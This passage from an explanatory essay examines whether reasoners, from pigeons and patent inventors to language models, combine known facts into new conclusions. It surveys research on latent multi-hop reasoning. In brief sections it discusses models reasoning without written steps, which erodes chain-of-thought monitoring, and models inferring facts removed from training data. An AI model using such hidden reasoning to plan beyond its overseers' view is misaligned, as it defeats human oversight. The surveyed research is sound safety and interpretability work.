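A deflationist can accept R3 for these pigeons and still point out that it shows little. The birds combined the two skills without being told to, but they apparently did not know what the box was for. If that counts as reasoning, so does much that few people would call intelligent. The researchers also gave more help than R3 suggests. They chose the skills the problem required, then put the birds in a chamber with a box, a banana and almost nothing else to do. That task is very different from choosing among 10,000 pairs of facts about Tesla and radon.

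Defenders of the counter-argument can reply that the birds did something new in an obvious sense, and that the controls show how much it depended on the right earlier learning. They can also ask how anyone knows that human insight is different. Epstein lists Hull, Maier and Poincaré among those who traced new behaviour to the connection of old skills or ideas. If people also solve problems this way, a simple mechanism is no reason to deny that the result is reasoning. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats "it was only association" as decisive, but it does not address the birds' choice between the two boxes, since a person would almost certainly have chosen differently.

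### When two documents make an invention obvious

Patent law has had to turn "without being told how" into a rule. A patent lets its owner stop other people from making or selling an invention for a limited time, and patent offices should refuse one for anything obvious. Under US law, the test is whether the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. This imaginary person knows all the relevant published work, which lawyers call the prior art, so D1 holds by assumption. Since most inventions combine known parts, the argument is usually about whether the skilled person would have combined them.

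For decades, the US courts that heard patent appeals used the "teaching, suggestion or motivation" test. Under this test, a combination of known parts was obvious only if the prior art, the nature of the problem or the skilled person's general knowledge gave a reason to combine them. In its strict form, the test in effect required a document that suggested the combination.

The Supreme Court loosened the test in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). The patent covered an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor attached to a fixed part of the pedal assembly. Adjustable pedals and electronic sensors already existed. The appeals court had found no specific enough reason in the earlier patents to combine them this way, partly because those patents dealt with other problems. The Supreme Court disagreed, because car makers' switch to electronic engine controls gave designers a reason to add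 a sensor, and designers already knew that wires on moving parts wear out, which was a reason to attach it to a fixed part. The Court wrote that the skilled person is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". The reason to combine could therefore come from market demand or common sense as well as from a document. But the Court also said an invention is not obvious merely because each of its parts was already known, so it did not accept the step from D1 to D4.

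The European Patent Office (EPO) usually proceeds in three steps. The examiner picks the closest earlier product or method, works out what technical problem the invention solves compared with it, and asks whether a skilled person facing that problem would have arrived at the invention. Something must have prompted that person to try it in the expectation of some improvement; it is not enough that they *could* have done so. The examiner must also state the problem without hinting at the solution, whereas the wording of the Tesla question revealed the route.

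Suppose nobody has yet made a baby's bottle with a band that turns red when the milk is too hot. One document describes an ordinary bottle and mentions that parents test the milk on their wrists. Another describes a novelty mug with colour-changing ink that reveals a hidden picture when the drink is hot. An inventor puts the ink on the bottle.

Under the strict US test, the examiner may find no reason to combine the two, because the mug is for amusement and the document does not mention safety or babies. After *KSR*, the examiner can argue that parents had a known need, and that the ink would do on a bottle exactly what it does on a mug. At the EPO, the problem would be how to help parents tell more easily whether milk is too hot. A skilled person could certainly have used the ink, but whether he would have depends on whether he had any reason to look at novelty mugs, and lawyers could argue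 that either way.

| What the mug document says about the ink | Strict US test | US after *KSR* | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reveals a picture | Probably not obvious | Probably obvious | Arguable |
| It could also warn people about hot drinks | Probably obvious | Probably obvious | Probably obvious |
| It should never go on anything that people sterilise | Probably not obvious | Probably not obvious | Probably not obvious |

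Only one sentence of the mug document changes across the three rows. The inventor may never have seen that document, and may have had the same idea in the same way in every row. The tests measure how far the published record pointed towards the invention, which can differ a great deal from how much reasoning the inventor did.

### Why routes look obvious afterwards

Anyone who has just read about the general and the doctor together may find it hard to believe that four in five students missed the connection. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. In a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, participants who had read how a historical conflict ended gave that outcome a higher probability than those who had not, even when asked to judge as if they did not know it.

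Patent examiners have trouble avoiding the bias because they read the invention first and then search for its parts. They end up with the two or three relevant documents, while the inventor may have started with thousands. A US court in 1966 pictured the inventor in a workshop with the prior art hanging on the walls, but only somebody who already knew the invention could have chosen what to hang there.

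The legal scholar Gregory Mandel tested the effect of hindsight in 2006 by asking people to act as jurors in a patent case. In one scenario, about a quarter of those who did not know the invention thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with about three-quarters of those who knew it. The strict US test partly protected against this by making examiners point to evidence from before the invention. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court acknowledged the danger but thought a rigid rule against using common sense went too far. However, hindsight distorts common sense too, so the looser test probably makes such mistakes more likely.

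The same bias affects arguments about D2. A finished chain contains only the links that worked, in the right order. Each step then looks routine, so readers may underestimate how hard the chain was to find.

### What a patent does not measure

Patent law also has aims unrelated to measuring reasoning. Patents are meant to encourage people to invent things and publish how they work. If an invention would soon have appeared anyway, the public gains little by granting exclusive rights to it. Courts therefore consider practical evidence, such as whether others had tried and failed, or whether the product sold well. Failed attempts suggest that the solution was hard to find, but good sales may only reflect good marketing.

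US law also does not bar a patent because of how the inventor made the invention. Someone can patent an invention found by lucky accident or through years of blind testing. But an inventor who works out something brilliant alone cannot patent it if an earlier document, even an obscure one, already describes it. In Boden's terms, that inventor was P-creative but not H-creative.

New tools can change the answer as well. If ordinary engineers routinely ask a language model which materials change colour in the heat, the imaginary engineer should presumably be able to ask too, and the baby's bottle becomes easier to call obvious. In April 2024, the US patent office asked for public comments on how AI affects the prior art and the skilled person's abilities. Its November 2025 guidance on AI-assisted inventions deals with who counts as the inventor, who must be human. In 2025, a European Patent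 Office board of appeal held in T 1193/23 that an answer from ChatGPT does not necessarily show how a skilled person would understand a technical term. The law professor Ryan Abbott argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that if inventive machines become standard tools, the bar could rise until hardly anything is patentable. An invention that was not obvious in 2020 might then be obvious in 2030, even though the steps to it are the same.

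### How much of a hint?

Hints come in degrees, although R3 is worded as if the reasoner either was told the route or wasn't. Some of Gick and Holyoak's students had the story in memory but heard no mention of it, some were told that one of three stories might help, and some had the right story in front of them and were told to use it. In the first experiment, the experimenter also reminded students of the story if they got stuck, and all ten solved the problem.

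Some hints can be roughly measured in bits, the unit of information used above for deductions. If exactly one of the 10,000 pairs of facts about Tesla and radon works, and all are equally likely beforehand, finding it takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A hint to use Tesla's age at death leaves 50 pairs, one in every 200, so it supplies log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. By this measure, the person who gave the hint did more than half of the selecting, and the reasoner still has to supply the other 5.7 bits.

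The calculation depends on what one counts as a candidate, and real candidates are never equally likely. It also leaves out the fact that setting a problem hints that it has a solution. Some of the students who had no story asked the experimenter whether the tumour problem really had one. Pupils rarely need to ask this in an exam, because they can assume that every question has an answer and that they have learned the methods for finding it. That assumption gives them a reason to keep looking, even though it doesn't shorten the list of pairs. Someone working on an open problem has no such assurance, and neither does an AI system unless the researchers who set the task provide it.

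## Can language models join facts they learned separately?

The question about Tesla's age and the element radon already sets out the steps, so answering it only requires recalling two facts and joining them, which is routine according to D2. Yet for years, language models that could recall each fact separately often failed to join them.

In 2023 Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. As Balesni, Korbak and Evans explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it can answer both single questions. A model that knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 of the joined questions correctly has a gap of 40%. Press's team found that larger versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 knew more single facts, but their gap was no smaller. The gap did narrow when the models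 wrote out steps before answering.

### Two lookups in a single pass

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in its prompt, and each layer updates these lists. A layer can copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and it can add information the model learned in training about whatever a list represents. After the top layer, the model uses the last token's list to predict the next token.

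Balesni, Korbak and Evans use the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" To answer immediately, the model has to do two lookups in a single pass through its layers.

1. In the lower layers it recalls that John Lennon performed *Imagine*, so that the list at the word "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon.
2. In higher layers it uses this to recall that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono.

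The order matters because information only moves up through the layers. Suppose the model stores the fact about the performer in layer 20 and the fact about his wife in layer 10. By the time the model identifies Lennon, it has already passed the layer that could have supplied Ono. Writing a step down removes the problem, because the next pass then starts with "John Lennon" at the first layer.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises an experiment by Eden Biran and colleagues that supports this account. Biran's team found the bridge in early layers and the second lookup in later ones. They then copied the contents of a late layer back into an early layer, which gave the model another chance at the second lookup. This corrected up to 66% of the model's wrong answers, which suggests that in those cases it had the information it needed but got it too late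 to use.

### Facts about people who do not exist

A model that answers "Yoko Ono" may not have joined any facts, because many web pages mention her and *Imagine* together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans therefore fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on questions and answers about a made-up saga. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. To answer where Russ's spouse was born, a model must join these two facts.

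The researchers made 693 of these triplets of person, spouse and city.

- For 450 triplets, the models saw the two single facts and also the joined question with its answer, both with written steps and without. This gave them practice at joining.
- For the other 243, they saw only the single facts, in separate documents. The researchers kept the joined questions for the test.

With 30 wordings of every question and answer, this came to 68,580 training examples.

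All four models learned the individual facts. When they wrote out the steps, they also did well on new questions that joined those facts. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The two models that allowed a closer check showed no sign of partial learning either, since they assigned the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

Storing the facts in the wrong layers cannot explain such a complete failure. If training scattered the facts at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. The researchers also forced the order in Llama by training only its lower layers on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed at chance, even when they added a training objective that pushed the model to represent the spouse in an intermediate layer.

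Two other changes did help. The first was presenting the two facts together. Llama could answer some of the joined questions at once if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if the prompt contained them, mixed in with facts about ten other families. The result for training documents is weaker evidence that Llama can join facts because, as the researchers point out, a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document can learn to go straight from one to the other without using the bridge.

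The second was to pair an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language, and then asked who created her favourite language. Llama had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document could have connected him with Nadia. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama got more than 99% of the new facts right and about 65% of the real ones. When it had to join the two without writing out its steps, it got about 20% of the questions right.

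This 20% is the study's best evidence that a model can compose facts silently, because no shortcut could have produced it. But it is still a low score, since Llama should have answered about 65% of the joined questions if joining were automatic. It failed on roughly two-thirds of the questions for which it knew the facts.

### Facts a model can state but not use

Balesni, Korbak and Evans suggested a reason for the failures. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" prepares a model to output "Hay". But looking up Hay's birthplace requires the internal representation the model forms when it reads "Hay", and nothing in the training makes the two representations match.

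Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) altered facts about real people, such as that someone was now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact 97–100% of the time. But when asked in a single question for the head of state of that person's country, or similar questions, they were right only 30% of the time, compared with 51–54% on the same chains with the original facts. In between a quarter and just over half of their errors, they gave the intermediate answer, such as "Japan" instead of its head of state.

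Shi then recorded a model's internal state as it read "Japan" in a neutral sentence, and put that state in place of the bridge. This raised one fine-tuned model's accuracy on one version of the questions from under 30% to about 55%. In the untrained model, the same kind of transplant worked in the early and middle layers but failed in the late ones, as the two-lookup account predicts. Shi also changed the training so that a new fact produced this internal state from the start. The models then answered 62–71% of the joined questions correctly, more than they had with their original knowledge, without having trained on any joined questions.

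So the models still had the ability to join facts, but ordinary fine-tuning had stored the new fact in a form that the second lookup could not use.

### Pushkin and the goldenrod

Fine-tuned facts may therefore be a poor guide to what models can do with facts they learned in the ordinary way. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, published by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in January 2026, uses real facts but joins them in ways that hardly any document would. One three-hop question requires Alexander Pushkin's age at death (37), the 37th state to join the US (Nebraska), and that state's flower (the goldenrod). Greenblatt also chose the types of question so that always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues drop questions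 whose first and last items may have appeared together in training.

Without writing out intermediate steps, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions, not far above guessing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

If each join succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, Gemini would score 36% on three-hop questions and about 22% on four-hop questions. Its actual score was close to this on three hops but far lower on four. We would expect a sudden drop if the model were running out of layers, but this evidence is only suggestive because the questions at each length are not equally hard.

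Another comparison also suggests that the number of sequential steps matters. In 2023 Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death without writing out steps. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got it right in all 128 attempts. A model can recall both numbers at the same time and then add them. Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, and the model has to finish the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini got this right 80% of the time at best, and Opus 4.5 never did.

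### What counting to 300 does

Greenblatt's best scores came from prompts with filler tokens after the question. These were the numbers from 1 to 300, and they improved the scores considerably even though they contain no information about the answer.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops, no filler | 46% | 17% |
| Two hops, with filler | 60% | 31% |
| Three hops, no filler | 18% | 5% |
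| Three hops, with filler | 34% | 7% |

Filler tokens supplied in the prompt add no layers, so they cannot increase the number of steps a model can take in sequence. They do give the model more places to compute, because each extra token gets its own list of numbers. Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and found that both models used this extra space. When a question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the first atomic number appeared over the early filler tokens, the second over later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both atomic numbers were often still present but the sum was missing, which means the models had retrieved the two facts without combining them.

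The researchers also copied the filler's internal states from one question into another. This made the first question's answer much more probable, although the model switched to it only about 13% of the time on one task.

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to start its reply for it and count an attempt as wrong if any reasoning came back. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned first and the service did not return the reasoning, in which case its scores of 60% and 34% are too high. Forcing an immediate answer in this unusual way could also have lowered the scores. Opus 4 scored lower, but its scores do not depend on this workaround.

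### Why small models and large ones give different answers

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch, which let them control all the training data. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and so on, as well as one friend and one enemy. Every person had an ordinary biography, but only some also appeared in joined statements, such as one giving the birthday of somebody's friend.

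With the best of nine kinds of training text that joined facts, two-hop accuracy reached 0.76 for people who had appeared in joined statements. It stayed at about 0.01 for the others, even though the model knew most of the single facts about them. The 0.76 may reflect little composition, since the model had already read joined statements about those people. Karmim and colleagues think the model learned associations with particular people rather than a general way of joining facts.

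They conclude that such exposure is necessary for latent composition. But Llama answered some of the questions about Nadia and her favourite programming language, even though nobody had written a statement joining those facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two results in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They taught an eight-layer model symbolic facts and joined some of them in training. The model learned to answer new joined questions if their second link had been the second link in a joined training example, even if the first link had never been part of one. If the second link had appeared in training only as a single fact, the model always failed.

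A proposed explanation is that questions about a single fact give the upper layers too little training in looking up facts. The lower layers have already retrieved the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. A question that joins facts requires the upper layers to do a lookup of their own, and they can do this only for links they have been trained to look up.

In the Nadia experiment, the new fact came first and the natural one second. People have written a great deal about Scala, so Llama had probably been trained on plenty of text that described the language indirectly and then said something about it. In Karmim's experiment, the people without joined statements had friends and enemies only among themselves, so the model had no practice with either link. By this reasoning, Balesni, Korbak and Evans slightly overstated their finding when they said that one natural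 fact is enough, because they tested only chains in which the natural fact comes second.

Shi's results do not settle what happens when the altered fact comes last. The models answered 81–89% of questions correctly in that order, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. But Shi trained separately for each case, with 40 passes over the same few sentences, so the models may simply have repeated what they had just been trained on.

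Model size also matters. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens, and put all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of someone from the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Almost every model scored within five percentage points of that, although all of them could repeat a year stated directly in the prompt. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text.

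Large models can easily join facts that are given in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, mixed in with 16 decoy chains, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions of up to three hops. From memory, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, although they had learned every fact. When the facts are in the prompt, a model doesn't have to retrieve them from its own memory, where they can be stored in the wrong layer or the wrong form.

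A small model that fails to join facts may not have been trained long enough to learn how. Large models also have more layers in which to look up one fact and then use it to look up the next. Their training text states real facts in many wordings and combinations, while the small models were trained on facts in a few fixed formats. But the large models' text also gives them shortcuts to answers that don't require joining facts, and nobody can search all of it to rule those out. The small experiments show what training on single facts fails to teach, but they are not a reliable guide to the limits of a large model.

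### Running the layers twice

If a model fails because a fact is stored in too early a layer, one remedy is to run its internal state through the same layers again. This makes every stored fact available on the second pass. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a small model, which could then answer the questions it had always failed.

Language models cannot always join facts they learned separately. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested questions whose bridge, the item linking the two facts, had never served as a bridge in training. An ordinary looped model answered at most 1.2% of them correctly. A design that passes the bridge to the second loop as a word did much better. When they trained the best version to predict every token, as real language models do, it reached 78% on average, but its accuracy fell as training continued.

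The question became practical in September 2026, when *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for this kind of looping. Safety researchers worry because they rely on a model's written steps to see what it is planning.

Astra is much better than its predecessors at working without writing out its steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measured this ability by how long a task takes a person. It estimated that GPT-5.5 could answer, without written steps, about half of the questions that take people three minutes, and that this length had doubled roughly every year for frontier models since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because many of the tests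 were too easy for Astra, so the researchers had to add ten imaginary tests of harder tasks and assume that it would fail them all.

On N-hop lookup, one of the real tests, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%, with chains of up to ten hops. The name suggests that the prompt supplies the links. If so, the scores are weak evidence about whether the models can chain facts they remember. Still, Greenblatt's finding that models are near chance on four hops is eleven months old and may not hold for Astra.

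Looping may be only part of the reason. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without written steps improves with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, meaning the model predicts text better before developers train it further. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the link with perplexity. If this is right, this kind of reasoning will keep improving as models improve, with or without loops.

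### A city known only by its distances

In all these tests, the question indicates which facts to join. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues removed that help in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on documents that each gave a single distance between a known city and a place identified only by a code number, such as "City 50337".

Someone with a map and a pair of compasses can identify a city about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid by drawing three circles, which meet at Paris. In the test, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris, and answer questions about the city's country and food, without a map, the distances in its prompt or any written steps. In another experiment, a model trained on the results of single coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated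 patterns.

Models can do this yet fail to work out where Russ's wife comes from, probably because the model already had a rich representation of Paris, including its distances from other cities. Each training example nudged the model's representation of the code number towards whatever would best predict the distances, and Paris predicted all of them. The model had no such representation of Hay or Showing.

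On this explanation, nobody told the model which clues to combine, as R3 requires, but the model combined them during training, through many small adjustments. A deflationist could fairly call that curve-fitting, though someone who accepts that people also learn things without noticing how may be less sure. The result is a genuine inference in one respect, because the model learned a fact that no document contained.

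This matters for safety because a developer might try to keep a dangerous fact from a model by deleting every statement of it from the training text. If enough indirect evidence remains, the model may still be able to infer the fact, and a search for the fact itself would not find that evidence. Treutlein's team made the inference easy by giving the model many clues about one simple unknown, and hints scattered through ordinary text could be much harder to combine. But a model that can recall the hints can also reason about them in writing, which is the more reliable way to join facts.

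### Knowing a fact and being able to use it

Language models can join facts they learned separately when they write out the steps. The models in the made-up saga joined facts that no document had put together, and they only had to write down the spouse's name before looking up the city. D2 seems right about this kind of joining, at least when the question already determines which facts to use.

Models can sometimes join separately learned facts without writing out the steps, and the best ones do so much more often than in 2023. Whether they succeed depends on how they learned the facts as well as whether they learned them. This is a problem for D1, which treats knowing a link as a yes-or-no matter. Shi's models knew a person's new country well enough to name it, but often not well enough to name its head of state. A deflationist who says that such a model "already knew" both links cannot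 also assume that it could join them.

The deflationist can reply that a harder task doesn't necessarily take a more original idea. Adding up a long column of figures in your head is harder than doing it on paper, but the idea is no newer. This seems right, because the chain from Pushkin to the goldenrod is the same whether or not a model writes down "37" and "Nebraska" along the way, and Greenblatt chose it in both cases.

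## How can one tell whether a model composed an answer or recalled it?

A language model that answers "radon" to the Tesla question may have gone from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon, or it may have produced the word in some other way. One can't tell which from the answer alone. There are four main possibilities.

- A recalled answer: the training text contained this question, or one very like it, along with the answer.
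- A shortcut: some association led to the right answer and skipped the bridge.
- A recalled template: the model had met the route before with other content. A pupil who has solved 5x + 1 = 16 can solve 2x + 1 = 9 by the same steps.
- A fresh composition: the model joined known links along a route it had never met.

The recalled template is a mixed case. The model joins links that nobody had joined before, but the route came from its training text, so R3 fails.

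### Does the model know both facts?

A model that gets a question joining several facts wrong may not know one of the facts. Asking for each fact once is a weak check, because a model can give the right date under one wording and a wrong date under another. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a wrong answer as a failure to join facts only if the model gave every date consistently across several wordings and answered each sub-question correctly on its own. The consistency check removed 15–44% of the cases that would have passed on the sub-questions alone.

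Three small models gave the single facts with about equal reliability (88–90%), but their results differed when they were asked which of two events came first. One failed on none of 17 questions, another on 3 of 25, and the third on 9 of 19, which is about what guessing would produce. The samples are small, but the gap between the best model and the worst is too big to put down to luck.

Ignorance can't explain these failures, though other factors might. The researchers examined 251 failures from the whole test and attributed 28% to scoring or formatting. When they let one model reason at length, it corrected 23 of its 32 failures on questions about four or more events.

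A correct answer is less informative, because a model can know both dates and still answer from something else, such as a timeline in its training text that lists the telephone before the aeroplane. Comparing two dates is also an easier way of joining facts than answering a two-hop question, because the model can look up the year of the first flight without knowing the year of the telephone.

### Scarlett Johansson and the 1984 Olympics

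To answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", a model can combine the facts that she was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted that year's Games. But it can also answer "the United States" without using her birth year, because Johansson is American and many web pages mention her together with the United States. The United States is also a good guess for almost any question about which country hosted something.

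Yang and colleagues tried to remove both kinds of shortcut from their two-hop questions.

1. They chose kinds of fact that people rarely combine in writing.
2. They dropped every question whose first and last items appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. Most developers keep their training text private, so this public collection had to stand in for it.
3. They asked each question again without the name, as in "the year the person was born". If a model still gave the right answer, they did not count that question for that model.
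4. They also left out replies in which the model wrote down the bridge or listed several possible answers.

Averaged across models, the success rate on filtered questions was about a third of the rate on similar unfiltered questions. For 85% of the questions in an older set about celebrities, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection.

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 92.8% of the filtered questions when it wrote out steps, but only 7.6% when it didn't. Without written steps, it succeeded 84.5% of the time when the bridge was a country and 5.7% of the time when it was a year. The overall figure is low because about 96% of the questions had a year as the bridge.

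Nobody knows why countries are so much easier. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already joined. If so, the models were trained on that kind of chain, and the filters could not detect this because they check for particular pairs of names. A model trained on many texts about the national anthems of people's home countries may have learned a template for such questions, even if none of those texts mentioned the nameed person and anthem together.

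The researchers could search all the training text of one model, OLMo 7B. The model learned both single facts behind 110 questions whose answers it was unlikely to be guessing. At some point in training it correctly answered 13 of the questions that joined the two facts, and for 12 of them it had learned the single facts first. For example, it learned that Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is in the Philippines and that the country's anthem is "Lupang Hinirang". It then named the anthem of the university's country, although the university and the anthem had never appeared in the same training sequence. Twelve cases is a small sample, but the researchers could check them against the actual training text instead of a stand-in.

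### BLIF, TARN and ZENT

Another approach keeps the structure of a problem and replaces the familiar words. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) does this with the Novel Operator Test. A logical operator such as AND joins two statements, and "A AND B" is true only if both A and B are true. The test uses operators with invented names and defines each one in the prompt. For example, "A BLIF B" is true only when A is true and B is false.

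Suppose the problem is (A BLIF B) BLIF C, where A is true, B is false and C is true. A BLIF B is true, so the next step is "true BLIF true", which is false. The researchers made chains of up to ten such steps and compared four invented operators with four ordinary ones. They also included ZENT, an invented name for the ordinary operator XOR ("one or the other but not both").

On chains of five steps, GPT-4o scored 99.5% with both the ordinary and the invented operators. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 98.5% with the ordinary operators and 87.5% with the invented ones, a gap of 11 points that widened to 28 at eight and nine steps. Llama had trouble with the less familiar rules rather than the strange names, because it still scored 92–100% on ZENT at six to ten steps. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, scored 98–100% on every group of operators at every length.

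A model could score well on some of these problems by always giving the same answer. With random inputs, a chain of five ANDs is true only when all six inputs are true, so a model that always said "false" would be right about 98% of the time. With the invented operator QUEX, always saying "true" would have scored almost 100% on nine-step chains, but Llama scored 40%. Its wrong answers averaged two tokens, compared with about 340 for its right ones, so when it failed, it usually had not tried to work through the steps.

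Good scores on this test make it unlikely that a model recalled particular sentences, but they don't rule out that it followed a template. The invented operators are all standard logical functions (TARN means "neither A nor B"), and looking up one row of a table after another is a familiar procedure. The prompt also states which operators to apply and in what order.

The test showed two ways a score can be misleading. GPT-4o scored 44% on ZENT at five steps when the researchers cut replies off at 256 tokens, but 100% with a higher limit, because it needed more space to work through the steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors at seven steps, and in every one it wrote out all the steps correctly and then gave the wrong final answer. Anyone checking only the answers would have concluded that it could not follow the chain.

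Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, changed the facts instead of the rules. They put two facts in the prompt with a question that required both, then replaced the names and dates in the answers with gibberish. Meta's LLaMA 2 fell from 74 to 49 on a measure of how many words a reply shares with the right answer. Google's Flan-T5, which its developers had trained on similar reasoning tasks, went from 96 to 97. Both models are long out of date.

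The researchers suggest that Flan-T5 may have been reasoning from one fact to the next, but another of their results makes me doubt it. When they gave Flan-T5 only the second fact, which usually contains the answer, it still scored 95. It could have been picking the most likely phrase out of the second fact, which would work just as well with gibberish. A model can pass a test with changed names by using a cue that the change left in place, so it helps to also remove one of the links and see whether the score drops.

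### Longer chains and branching ones

The long method for multiplying two numbers is the same whether they have three digits or five. Someone who has learned the method can multiply longer numbers than they have practised on, but someone who has memorised examples can't.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to make the best-known early case that language models match patterns. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. After the researchers fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones, even when it was also trained on worked solutions. Continuing the training long after the scores had levelled off did not help.

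A model may match parts of a new problem with parts of problems from its training. It can also get some digits of a product without doing the full multiplication. For example, 347 × 268 = 92,996, and the last digit is 6 because 7 × 8 = 56. The models learned regularities like this one, so some of their wrong answers had correct first or last digits.

Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers might have inherent trouble with long problems because errors compound, and each added step is another chance to make one. The argument is weaker for a model that can notice a mistake and go back.

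A problem can also branch. In *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) tested models on how regions of space relate to one another. If region A touches B from outside, and B partly overlaps C, then A could be apart from C, touch it, overlap it or lie inside it. A second path from A to C, through other regions, leaves a different set of possibilities, and the solver has to find the one relation that both sets allow.

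The prompt contained a table of all the rules. On nine-step paths, o3-mini solved 90% of problems with one path, 48% with two and 30% with three. Guessing would have scored 12.5%. If the model had a 90% chance of following each path correctly and made no other errors, it would have scored 81% with two paths and 73% with three. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from tracking several sets of possibilities and comparing them. This estimate is rough because a path that settles the answer alone is probably easier to follow than one that leaves several options open.

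Success on longer problems can be misleading too. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on paths of two to four steps and tested it on two paths of nine steps. It solved all ten problems where the two regions were identical and none of the 17 where the first region lay well inside the second. It had apparently learned that when all but one of the links on a path are "identical", the remaining link gives the answer. This rule is correct at any length, but it lets the model skip nearly all of the step-by-step reasoning.

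### Eight disks and three pegs

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the seven onto it. The player moves the seven the same way, starting with the top six, and so on down to one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen.

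In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested models that write long chains of thought on the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles. They reported that performance collapsed on harder versions, beginning at seven or eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles grew harder still, the models also wrote less. The researchers took the results as evidence of a limit on reasoning.

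The critics replied that the models could produce a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and failed only at listing the moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes preliminary tests in which several of the same models wrote, with very high accuracy, a short program to solve the puzzle for fifteen disks. It also points out that a puzzle with a long solution can be easy, as the Tower of Hanoi is, because each move follows from a simple rule. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some versions of River Crossing, another puzzle in the original test, had no solution.

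The Apple team answered part of this by noting that the models were not running out of room, since with eight disks they typically made their first illegal or wrong move at around move 40 of 255. These early errors are good evidence that the models were unreliable at carrying out steps, but weak evidence that they could not find the steps, because even a person who knows the rule perfectly might slip somewhere in 255 moves without disks to look at.

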